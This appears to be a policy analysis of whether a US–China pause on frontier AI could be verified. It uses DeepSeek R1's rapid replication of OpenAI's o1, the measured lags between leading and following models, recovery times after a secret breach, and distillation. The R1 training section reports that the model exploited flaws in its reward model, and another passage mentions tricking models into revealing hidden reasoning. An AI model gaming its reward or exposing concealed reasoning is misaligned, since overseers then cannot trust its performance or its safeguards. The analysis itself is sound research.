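The United States could watch for this mistake but would struggle to detect it early. Four months into the pause, China would be four months behind if it had been progressing at half speed and two months behind if at full speed. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the AI Futures Project's estimate of the current lead, and China could withhold its best models. American officials would have to resume development before they were sure, or risk falling behind.

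The United States could shorten the delay in restarting AI development by keeping chips and staff ready. Under the simplest form of halt that the AI Futures Project describes, companies would use all their compute to serve customers, so the data centres would keep running. Engineers could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, and companies might prepare training data for later. The project sees these as weaknesses in a pause, but they would also help the United States restart.

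### Pausing to protect a later lead

Holding back could eventually leave the United States further ahead if it used the time to protect its models. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies are far from able to withstand attacks by a nation state. If they race to superhuman AI before they can, China may steal it and soon have the same capabilities. Parrack calls a lead "functionally illusory" when a rival can take most of it overnight, and cites 2024 RAND research as showing that companies would probably need help to defend themselves against states.

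Suppose the United States pauses for six months with a six-month lead, while China advances at half speed. The lead falls to three months. During the pause, the United States limits theft and distillation enough that China stays at half speed even after American progress resumes. The lead then grows by half a month every month, returning to six months after half a year and reaching nine after a full year. If security had stayed weak and China had kept pace, the lead would have remained at six months, and a single theft could have wiped it out.

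The example depends on security work succeeding quickly, which is optimistic. American companies would also have to prevent distillation of the models they sell. And China might not stay at half speed if it learned to do more research by itself during the pause.

Some safety rules also help with security. Astral Codex Ten notes that California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights, and that tracking chip locations could help stop smuggling and monitor a future pause.

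In a pledge between the two states, however, stronger American security would also make a secret American breach more rewarding, because China would find it harder to copy the result. China might reasonably see an American pause to improve security as preparation for a larger lead. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before their advantage became durable. The United States would therefore have to give China some assurance about how it would use its better-protected models, for instance by accepting inspections that could detect a secret American project.

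## What the DeepSeek episode of 2025 showed

DeepSeek's R1 largely matched OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, within about four months, even though OpenAI kept most of its method secret. DeepSeek then published its own method in unusual detail, which shows what a Chinese company needed to catch up and how much of that it already had.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, and let customers use an early version, o1-preview. Before answering, o1 wrote out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in which it could correct mistakes or try another approach. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high school students, compared with 12 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

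The announcement gave competitors some useful hints. OpenAI wrote that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Its graphs showed that o1 improved steadily with more of this training and more time to think about each question. OpenAI also published a few examples of o1-preview's chains of thought.

OpenAI didn't publish the algorithm, the training problems or the amount of compute it used for o1. It also hid the model's chains of thought from customers, who saw only a summary. Its stated reasons included "competitive advantage", user experience and a wish to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning. Developers still had to pay for the hidden text, as Willison pointed out in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

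Ten weeks later, on November 20, DeepSeek (2024) put R1-Lite-Preview online, with its whole chain of thought visible to users. The company said the model equalled o1-preview on AIME and another mathematics test. One observer who had believed that Chinese companies were at least a year behind no longer knew what to think (*DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*). This first version was smaller than R1 and used a different base model, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

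DeepSeek released R1 with open weights on January 20, 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. The next day, Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* called R1 a true replication of o1. The table compares R1 with the December version of o1 and with DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, which was built on the same base model as R1. The scores come from DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which uses OpenAI's published results for o1 because that model was difficult to access from mainland China.

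| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 | o1 (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024, per cent) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond, per cent) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Editing code in several languages (Aider-Polyglot, per cent) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA, per cent) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

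R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming contests, where a computer can easily check the answers. It trailed in practical coding and was far behind in factual knowledge.

Four months is only a rough measure of the lag. OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it, as Epoch AI notes, so its real lead was longer. DeepSeek also had a head start, because in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, it had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced o1's approach within about two weeks of the announcement, so some rivals may have been faster than DeepSeek.

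### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, meaning one trained only to predict the next piece of a text. It has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion at a time. The company had trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), mostly in Chinese and English.

It first used this base to make an experimental model called R1-Zero. The training problems covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, and all had answers that a program could check. Each round of training worked as follows:

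1. The model writes 16 answers to a question.
2. A program rewards each answer that is correct, and also rewards the model for marking off its reasoning from its final answer.
3. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the 16 and adjusts the model to make the better answers more likely.

DeepSeek calls this algorithm group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The strength of each adjustment depends on a quantity called the advantage:

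advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. Comparing answers within a group also takes less compute than an older method, which needs a second large model to estimate how well each answer should do.

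R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each. DeepSeek hadn't given it any examples of good reasoning. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, concludes that base models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. To bring it out, a developer needs hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough compute. The method is much less suited to tasks such as writing, where no program can tell whether an answer is right. DeepSeek even left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check.

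R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages. Two stages used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Arena-Hard, in the last column, measures how well a model answers general requests.

| Stage | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 53.6 |
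| 1. Small starting dataset | Fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning | 59.0 | 77.0 |
| 2. First reinforcement learning | Rewarded correct answers and keeping to one language | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| 3. Larger dataset | Fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| 4. Second reinforcement learning | Added rewards for helpfulness and safety | 79.8 | 92.3 |

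DeepSeek made the small starting dataset from R1-Zero's correct answers. People rewrote some in a more conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote others in the same way, and people checked the results. For the larger dataset, the model from stage 2 answered each question several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and the company added about 200,000 on other tasks, such as writing and translation.

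In the last stage of training, a reward model, an AI model trained to score answers, scored the answers that a program couldn't check. DeepSeek used these scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. When they were used for longer, the model being trained learned to exploit flaws in the scoring, and it got worse at programming as its rewards went up.

R1-Zero was nearly as good at mathematics as the finished R1. The later stages mainly turned it into a product people would want to use. A government that secretly wanted a model for research or code-breaking might skip most of that work.

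### What the training cost

DeepSeek's first paper on R1 gave no cost, according to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*. The figure of about $6 million that circulated in January 2025 was the cost of training the base model. In September the company added a cost for R1 of $294,000, and this figure soon appeared in headlines such as CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

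The smaller figure covers 147,000 hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 took 41,000, and the fine-tuning data took 5,000. The figure leaves out the base model, salaries and preparatory experiments on a smaller model, for which DeepSeek used different chips. The base model and R1 together cost about $6.3 million, still well below the tens of millions that rival models reportedly cost, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

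Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding its costs, but Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calls that implausible. The bigger mistake was to treat the price of the final training runs as the price of catching up, because catching up also requires experiments. DeepSeek had far more chips than the 512 on which it trained R1. Amodei, citing unconfirmed estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that the company had about 50,000. He estimated that a million such chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, so DeepSeek's chips were probably worth a billion or more.

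The number of operations, or individual calculations, that chips perform during training allows a better comparison between R1 and o1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1, including its base model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for o1 is ten times as many, 4 × 10²⁵, but it calls this a speculative guess. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little to the total.

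A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. For DeepSeek's base model this gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The base model therefore accounts for most of R1's total cost, so adding the ability to reason was cheap only for a company that did not have to train a strong base model first.

Amodei thought DeepSeek's low costs fitted the existing trend, in which the cost of reaching a given level of capability fell about fourfold each year. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and DeepSeek-V3 seven months later, in December. At Amodei's rate, costs would have fallen a little more than twofold in that time, much less than the tenfold difference in Epoch AI's figures. DeepSeek may have been unusually efficient, or the guess for o1 may be too high.

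Investors reacted to the low costs by selling technology shares, and Nvidia's share price crashed.

### Whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI's answers

According to media reports in January 2025, OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied this, telling the experts who reviewed its paper for Nature that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reports.

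DeepSeek does admit to a less direct connection with OpenAI's models. Some of the web pages its base model was trained on contained many answers written by those models. The company says it didn't seek these answers out, but accepts that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them. If the base model's knowledge ends in July 2024, as DeepSeek says, the pages can't have included answers from o1, because o1-preview came out two months later.

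The rest of DeepSeek's account is harder to check because it hasn't published the full training data. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples. But he thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested that the method was good enough without them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found DeepSeek's denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

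OpenAI also made copying harder, though not impossible, by hiding o1's reasoning. Amodei, who took no position on the allegation, told ChinaTalk that users can sometimes trick a model into revealing its hidden reasoning.

The evidence shows that some OpenAI text reached DeepSeek's base model through the web, and it strongly suggests that a developer can train a model like R1 without copying o1's answers. It doesn't settle whether DeepSeek also used OpenAI's outputs deliberately. Neither do Anthropic's later accusations against DeepSeek, because they concern different models.

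For a pledge, whether a follower needs access to the leader's model matters more than exactly where the training data came from. If Tunstall is right, withholding a model wouldn't stop a capable rival that knew the general method and had its own strong base model.

### How observers read it, and what happened next

Amodei thought people were overreacting to R1's price. He considered it more important that China had a company able to build near-frontier models. For over a year, Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably China's most capable developer. Whether DeepSeek could stay near the frontier would depend on how many chips it could get. Amodei wanted tighter export controls to give the United States a lead of about two years, the longest that seemed feasible, and suggested using perhaps six months of it to work on safety.

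Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, also expected competitive Chinese models, predicting in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that China would probably match American models during 2025. He argued that this parity would be neither permanent nor decisive. Export controls can't easily stop a single training run, because even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their best models. The controls have more effect on everything else a country does with AI, such as running experiments and serving customers. Heim estimated that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China.

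R1 shows the limits of those controls. DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the American export rules of 2022. The United States banned their sale to China in 2023, but Chinese companies had already bought them.

The gap between open-weight and closed models was near its smallest when R1 came out, and it has grown since. This counts against Heim's prediction of parity but fits the broader argument that compute would matter more over time. Epoch AI quotes Zhipu AI's chief executive as saying the gap with the United States may be widening. R1 came out at an unusually favourable time for followers, when the new training method brought large gains for little compute and several developers were working on it at once.

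DeepSeek's openness also helped the method spread. Sun said that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have been inspired by R1 in some way. Several other Chinese companies followed DeepSeek in releasing open weights, including Baidu, which had previously kept its models closed. OpenAI had protected its method for only four months before a competitor published an equivalent one that anyone could use.

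### What DeepSeek could not have learned from a hidden project

OpenAI ended any detection delay itself by announcing o1. DeepSeek learned that day that a reasoning model was possible, that large-scale reinforcement learning could produce one, and what scores to aim for, none of which it could have learned from a hidden project.

Suppose a rival needs four months to match an advance like o1 once it has such hints. If the cheater has the model in September and the rival doesn't find out until the following September, the lead lasts 16 months. Twelve of those months pass before the rival knows about the model, so copying it as quickly as DeepSeek did would shorten the lead very little.

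DeepSeek might have built a reasoning model even if OpenAI had said nothing. It already had the algorithm and a strong base model, and was using reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning. If it would have, a secret lead would shrink as others made the same discovery independently. But a state that kept a pledge couldn't use such a discovery to train a full-sized model.

The small size of R1's training run raises a separate problem for inspectors. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 in about 12 days in total on 512 chips, around one per cent of the number it was thought to own. If a pledge allowed both states to keep their existing base models, either could secretly attempt a similar improvement using a small part of a declared data centre, and inspectors who looked only for huge new facilities would miss it. Developers now use much more compute for this kind of training, so a comparable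 jump today would probably be easier to notice.

The same low cost would help the complier recover. If it had a base model as good as the cheater's and learned the method, it could repeat a run of that size in under two weeks.

The episode is most relevant to an American breach, because the United States was ahead of China. If China had been secretly breaking a pledge, the United States would have had to notice a company that many outsiders underestimated even while it was publishing its work. Anthropic had been watching DeepSeek for more than a year, but investors reacted only after R1 was public.

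## How long AI leads last

DeepSeek took about four months to match o1, but one case can't show how long leads usually last. Researchers have since measured the lag between leaders and followers for many other models. Their estimates range from about five weeks to more than a year, mainly because the researchers use different tests and calculate the lag differently.

### Looking back and looking ahead

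Most measurements of the lag are made backward, by taking the follower's best model, finding when the leader first reached the same score, and counting the months in between. R1's four-month lag was measured this way. One can also start from the leader's best model and estimate how long the follower will need to match it. This forward-looking lag is a forecast until the follower gets there.

Suppose a leader scores 55 on some test in April and 75 in June, and a follower reaches 55 in July. The follower is three months behind, measured from when the leader had the same score. If it gains two points a month, it needs another ten months to reach 75, so it matches the June model 11 months after the leader built it. The second lag is longer because the leader made a sudden jump, and the two would be equal if both developers improved at the same steady pace.

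A state that has kept the pledge and discovers a cheater's secret model has to match what the cheater has now, so it needs an estimate of how long catching up will take. Nearly all published figures instead measure how long ago the leader had the capabilities that the follower has now.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated both for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16. Its preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was 155.5, between those of two OpenAI models from February and March. Looking backward, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Mythos Preview had an estimated score of 161. If Chinese models kept improving at their usual rate, they would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic's announcement. Moonshot's own trend pointed to late December, or 8.6 months. The margins of error of the two forecasts together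 run from 7 to 14 months.

### Measurements of general ability

The ECI assumes that each model has a single level of ability and that each benchmark has its own difficulty. It estimates both from all the available scores, so it can compare models that weren't tested on the same benchmarks.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026, it repeated the analysis for the first five months of that year and found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

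Epoch AI's method of measuring the lag favours followers. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculates them many times from random samples of the data. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. If Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag would be six months instead of four.

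The gap in points suggests a longer lag still. Epoch AI has found that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take about seven months:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

Four, six and seven months are therefore three descriptions of the same gap.

Estimates of the lag also depend on when it is measured. Between releases, the lag grows by one day every day. If a follower releases a model every four months, and each is four months behind on the day it comes out, the lag grows to eight months just before the next release and averages six. Epoch AI averages over every day, while most comments on a new Chinese model give the lag on release day, when it is shortest.

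Epoch AI also found that Chinese models were 7 months behind American ones on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a lag that ranged from 4 to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. This comparison treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point, which is usually stricter than the test for open-weight models.

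Today the lag of open-weight models and the lag of Chinese models are nearly the same, because most leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. Until the American company Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Chinese models were notably further behind than open-weight models in general. This helps explain why the average Chinese lag since 2023 is so much longer.

| Comparison | Period | Lag |
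|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter count |
| Chinese and American models, ECI | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models, nine public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, eight private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

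### Why private tests give longer lags

The last two rows of the table come from the same method, which measures the time between a closed model first passing each score and an open-weight model doing so. This lag is almost twice as long on private tests, whose questions developers can't see.

Developers may train models on problems similar to those in public tests, or the tests' questions and answers may reach the training data through the web. Epoch AI thinks developers of open-weight models plausibly tune them to public tests more aggressively than their closed competitors do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a fairly long lag, about seven months in September 2026, for open-weight models on one of its own tests, which uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

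How far DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, appeared to trail American models depended on the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, it was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its own tests before seeing any results and included some private ones. It estimated that V4 Pro was only about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

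V4 Pro nearly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a public test of graduate-level science, scoring 90 per cent against 91. It was further behind on CAISI's private programming test, with 44 per cent against 60, and on abstract puzzles that are mostly kept from the public, with 46 per cent against 63.

CAISI combines the results in much the same way as the ECI. A model's chance of solving a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty:

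chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 14 times better, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, it should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

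Private tests can also exaggerate a lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, which sometimes set them up badly. This is unlikely to explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science test. Leading developers may also have had an advantage on some private tests. OpenAI, for example, had access to FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which could have raised its score and made open-weight models look further behind.

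Even so, a government planning for a rival's secret model should give more weight to the private tests, because it cares about how models handle problems their developers haven't prepared them for. The lag in everyday work could be even longer if closed developers learn more from their many paying customers, though nobody has measured this well.

### Hacking and biology

For an agreement about dangerous capabilities, the lag in those capabilities matters more than an average lag across school mathematics and programming. AISI's July estimate of the lag in hacking was four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

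On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On AISI's simulated network attacks, it was nearly seven months behind. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also can't tell whether the model failed at the hacking itself or at keeping a long plan going.

In October, Epoch AI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with its own index of hacking skills. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the model was six to seven months behind.

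Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's network simulations. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally on three new simulations with stronger defences, and that neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on October 23, four and a half months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. AISI concludes that the lag has "broadly held" since July.

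This result also allows a rough check on the forecasts. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at these simulations as Mythos Preview, a Chinese developer matched Mythos Preview's hacking skills six and a half months after Anthropic announced the model and eight months after Anthropic's staff began using it. Both gaps are shorter than the central forecasts of 8.6 to 11 months for general ability.

Tests of released models can overstate how far China lags in hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attack code and deliberately reduced it before release, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), so the company might have been able to catch up sooner than such tests indicate. A government that wanted the skill would presumably not reduce it.

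No comparable estimate of the lag seems to exist for dangerous biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes rapid improvement in every field the institute tests, with performance in some doubling every eight months, but it doesn't show how far behind followers are. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions but didn't check whether the answers were correct. General science tests have become too easy to measure the lag. Negotiators who wanted to limit AI's biological abilities would have to guess how soon others could match a secret model.

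### Whether the gap narrowed in late 2026

When Kimi K3 appeared in July, many people concluded that China had caught up. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. By scaling01's calculation, K3 lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months on that index, less than a third of its lag on the ECI.

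Coding and agent work make up 58 per cent of the index, and K3 was very good at both. Moonshot's own 35 tests also emphasised these skills, and none covered hacking, biology or chemistry. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the tests and Fable 5 on 12. On FrontierMath, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. K3 had therefore come close to the frontier in coding and agent work, which is commercially important, but remained about five months behind overall.

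Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in September, three points behind Fable 5, according to *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026). Artificial Analysis revised the index in October, and K3 scored 44 on the new version. K3's weights, which Moonshot had published in July, hadn't changed, so the new tests must account for the 13-point fall.

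Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the revised index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Schock (2026), in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*. This was 11 points higher than K3 had scored on the same version of the index, a gain made in three months. K3's older score of 57 came from an earlier version and isn't comparable. Moonshot trained K3 further rather than building a new base model. K3.1 Pro also ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

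By early December its score had fallen to 46 or 47, and it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The article gives no reason for the change. Different settings or a further revision of the index could explain the lower score, and newer American models could explain part of the wider gap. Either way, the three-point gap in October is poor evidence that China had nearly caught up.

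Companies that run benchmarks have good reasons to revise them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that each benchmark suits the models of a particular period, so one fixed set should not be used to judge all models. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a test, followers can appear to catch up because the leaders have no room left to improve. A harder test then makes the gap visible again. To track the gap over several years, it is safer to measure it in months than in points, provided each follower and leader took the same version of the test.

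CAISI's evaluations also appear to show the lead narrowing, from eight months over DeepSeek V4 Pro in April to about six over GLM-5.2 in June, but a change of tests may have produced much of the difference. The June evaluation left out the abstract puzzles, on which V4 Pro had done badly. On the seven programming, science and mathematics tests that CAISI gave both models, their scores differed by at most about two percentage points. GLM-5.2 did better on the hacking challenges, scoring 39 per cent against V4 Pro's 32, so some of the narrowing is probably real.

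| Chinese model | Released in 2026 | Measure | Lag behind the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | CAISI | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June | CAISI | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July | ECI (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 | July | Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | ECI | 6 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | Raschka | 3 months |

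The six-month figure for K3.1 Pro comes from the reply to Abu Baker's post about a short American slowdown. The shorter figure, exactly 93 days, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which also puts Ergo, an open-weight model from the American company Amazon, 177 days behind. EconoTimes attributes these figures to the Progress Index, which is only a few weeks old.

The measure changes at nearly every step in the table, so the drop from eight months to three within half a year may not mean that the lag shrank. On the ECI, the only measure that covers both Moonshot models and tries to capture general ability, the lag was about five months in July and six in October. That is no sign of narrowing, and the difference is too small to prove that the lag is growing.

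Hacking is the clearest exception. AISI has measured it in a similar way since 2025, and the lag there did shrink before levelling off.

Chinese models can also become much more useful without closing the gap, because both sides are improving. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, while K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks for which customers pay Anthropic. A state that fears falling behind has to care about the size of the gap, though a criminal or a company may care only whether a free model is good enough.

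The lag may grow in 2027 because Chinese developers are short of computing power. In late November, EconoTimes reported that Z.ai's next model might be delayed into the new year and that the time between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more.

### What public lags leave out

All these figures describe released models. Epoch AI acknowledges that leading developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the true lag is probably longer.

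Part of the error comes from the delay between building a model and releasing it. Suppose an American company uses each new model for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company does so for one month. If the Chinese company releases an equally capable model five months after the American one, it reached that level seven months after the American company did (5 + 3 − 1).

The backward-looking method produces a larger error when the leader has made a jump and keeps it to itself. The method measures Kimi K3's lag by finding an older American model of the same quality, which puts K3 about five months behind. Mythos Preview was much better than K3, so it doesn't affect this result, and the measured lag would be the same if Mythos Preview had been twice as far ahead.

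A pledge would make public estimates of China's lag even less useful. If the United States secretly broke a limit on capability, its companies would keep selling models at the permitted level. Chinese developers would reach that level after some months, and the measured lag would fall to zero. Meanwhile the secret American model could be getting further ahead, and the shrinking public gap would falsely reassure China.

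If China were the cheater, its public models would also stay at or below the limit. The measured American lead might hold steady or disappear, but neither result would show whether China had a better model in a hidden data centre. Public lags are therefore almost useless for detecting cheating by either country.

### From lags to recovery time

If one state broke a fixed limit for a year, a state that had kept to it would start a full year of progress behind, so the headline lag of four months understates how long it would take to catch up.

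The frontier has recently advanced 14 ECI points a year. The table shows how long a complier would need to make up 14 points if it improved as fast as one of today's leading developers. The annual rates are scaling01's estimates from July.

| The complier improves as fast as | ECI points per year | Time to gain 14 points |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 13.8 | 12 months |
| OpenAI | 14.3 | 12 months |
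| Z.ai | 16.2 | 10 months |
| Anthropic, not counting Mythos Preview | 18.1 | 9 months |
| Anthropic, counting Mythos Preview | 25 | 7 months |

If the United States cheated for a year, China would need about 10 to 12 months to match the model the United States had when it was caught. China could catch up faster if it learned the American methods or pooled its companies' chips. It could also take longer, because Moonshot and Z.ai achieved their rates while new American models kept appearing. Moonshot matched Mythos Preview in hacking in six and a half months, but that is closer to a best case, since Moonshot never had to stop training.

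In the earlier worked example, the complier discovered the cheating after 12 months, and the cheater's total advantage was 72 plus six times the recovery time in months. The total is 96 if recovery takes four months and 144 if it takes 12. Someone who assumed the four-month headline lag when recovery actually took 12 months would underestimate the advantage by a third.

Past lags don't show how quickly the United States would recover from Chinese cheating, because American developers have held the lead throughout. The rates in the table suggest a shorter recovery. In the earlier example of a Chinese breach at full speed, China led by six months, or 7 points, after a year. The United States could make that up in three to six months at Anthropic's higher rate or OpenAI's.

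All these recovery times assume that the cheater stops improving once the complier finds out. If the cheater kept gaining 14 points a year, a complier 14 points behind would need about 15 months to catch up, even at Anthropic's higher rate. At OpenAI's or Moonshot's rate, the complier would hardly close the gap.

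## How much followers gain from distillation

Chinese developers have improved at their recent rates while new American models kept appearing. American officials say these developers depend heavily on distillation. If that is right, they would slow down once they had no stronger models to copy, and need longer to recover from a secret American breach. If distillation matters less, China could recover sooner, but it could also get further in a breach of its own.

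### How distillation works

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. A developer usually proceeds in four steps:

1. It chooses prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. The choice determines which skills the student will learn.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.
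3. It filters out wrong, repeated or badly written answers. A program can check a sum, but other answers may need a person or another AI model to judge them.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time.

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report.

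The word originally had a narrower meaning. Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. In the technique that three researchers named knowledge distillation in 2015, the student learns to match all these probabilities. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal enough of them for this, as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Customers see only the finished text. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the two methods minimise different quantities at each token:

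matching probabilities: −(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + p₃ log q₃ + …)

learning from text: −log q of the token that the teacher wrote

Suppose the teacher model gives three words probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. A developer with full access sees all three numbers, while a customer sees one word and would have to repeat the question many times to estimate how likely the others were. Over enough answers, the frequency of each word matches its probability, so training on text can give the same result but needs more data. Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate the probabilities, which makes an open-weight or stolen model a more informative teacher than a paid service.

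A strong model can also help train another model without giving it examples to imitate. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the American security think tank CNAS, includes two such uses in its definition: cleaning up training data and grading a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Some grading takes little intelligence, such as checking a sum, but judging whether a student has correctly translated a whole program into another programming language takes a very capable model.

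### What R1 taught smaller models

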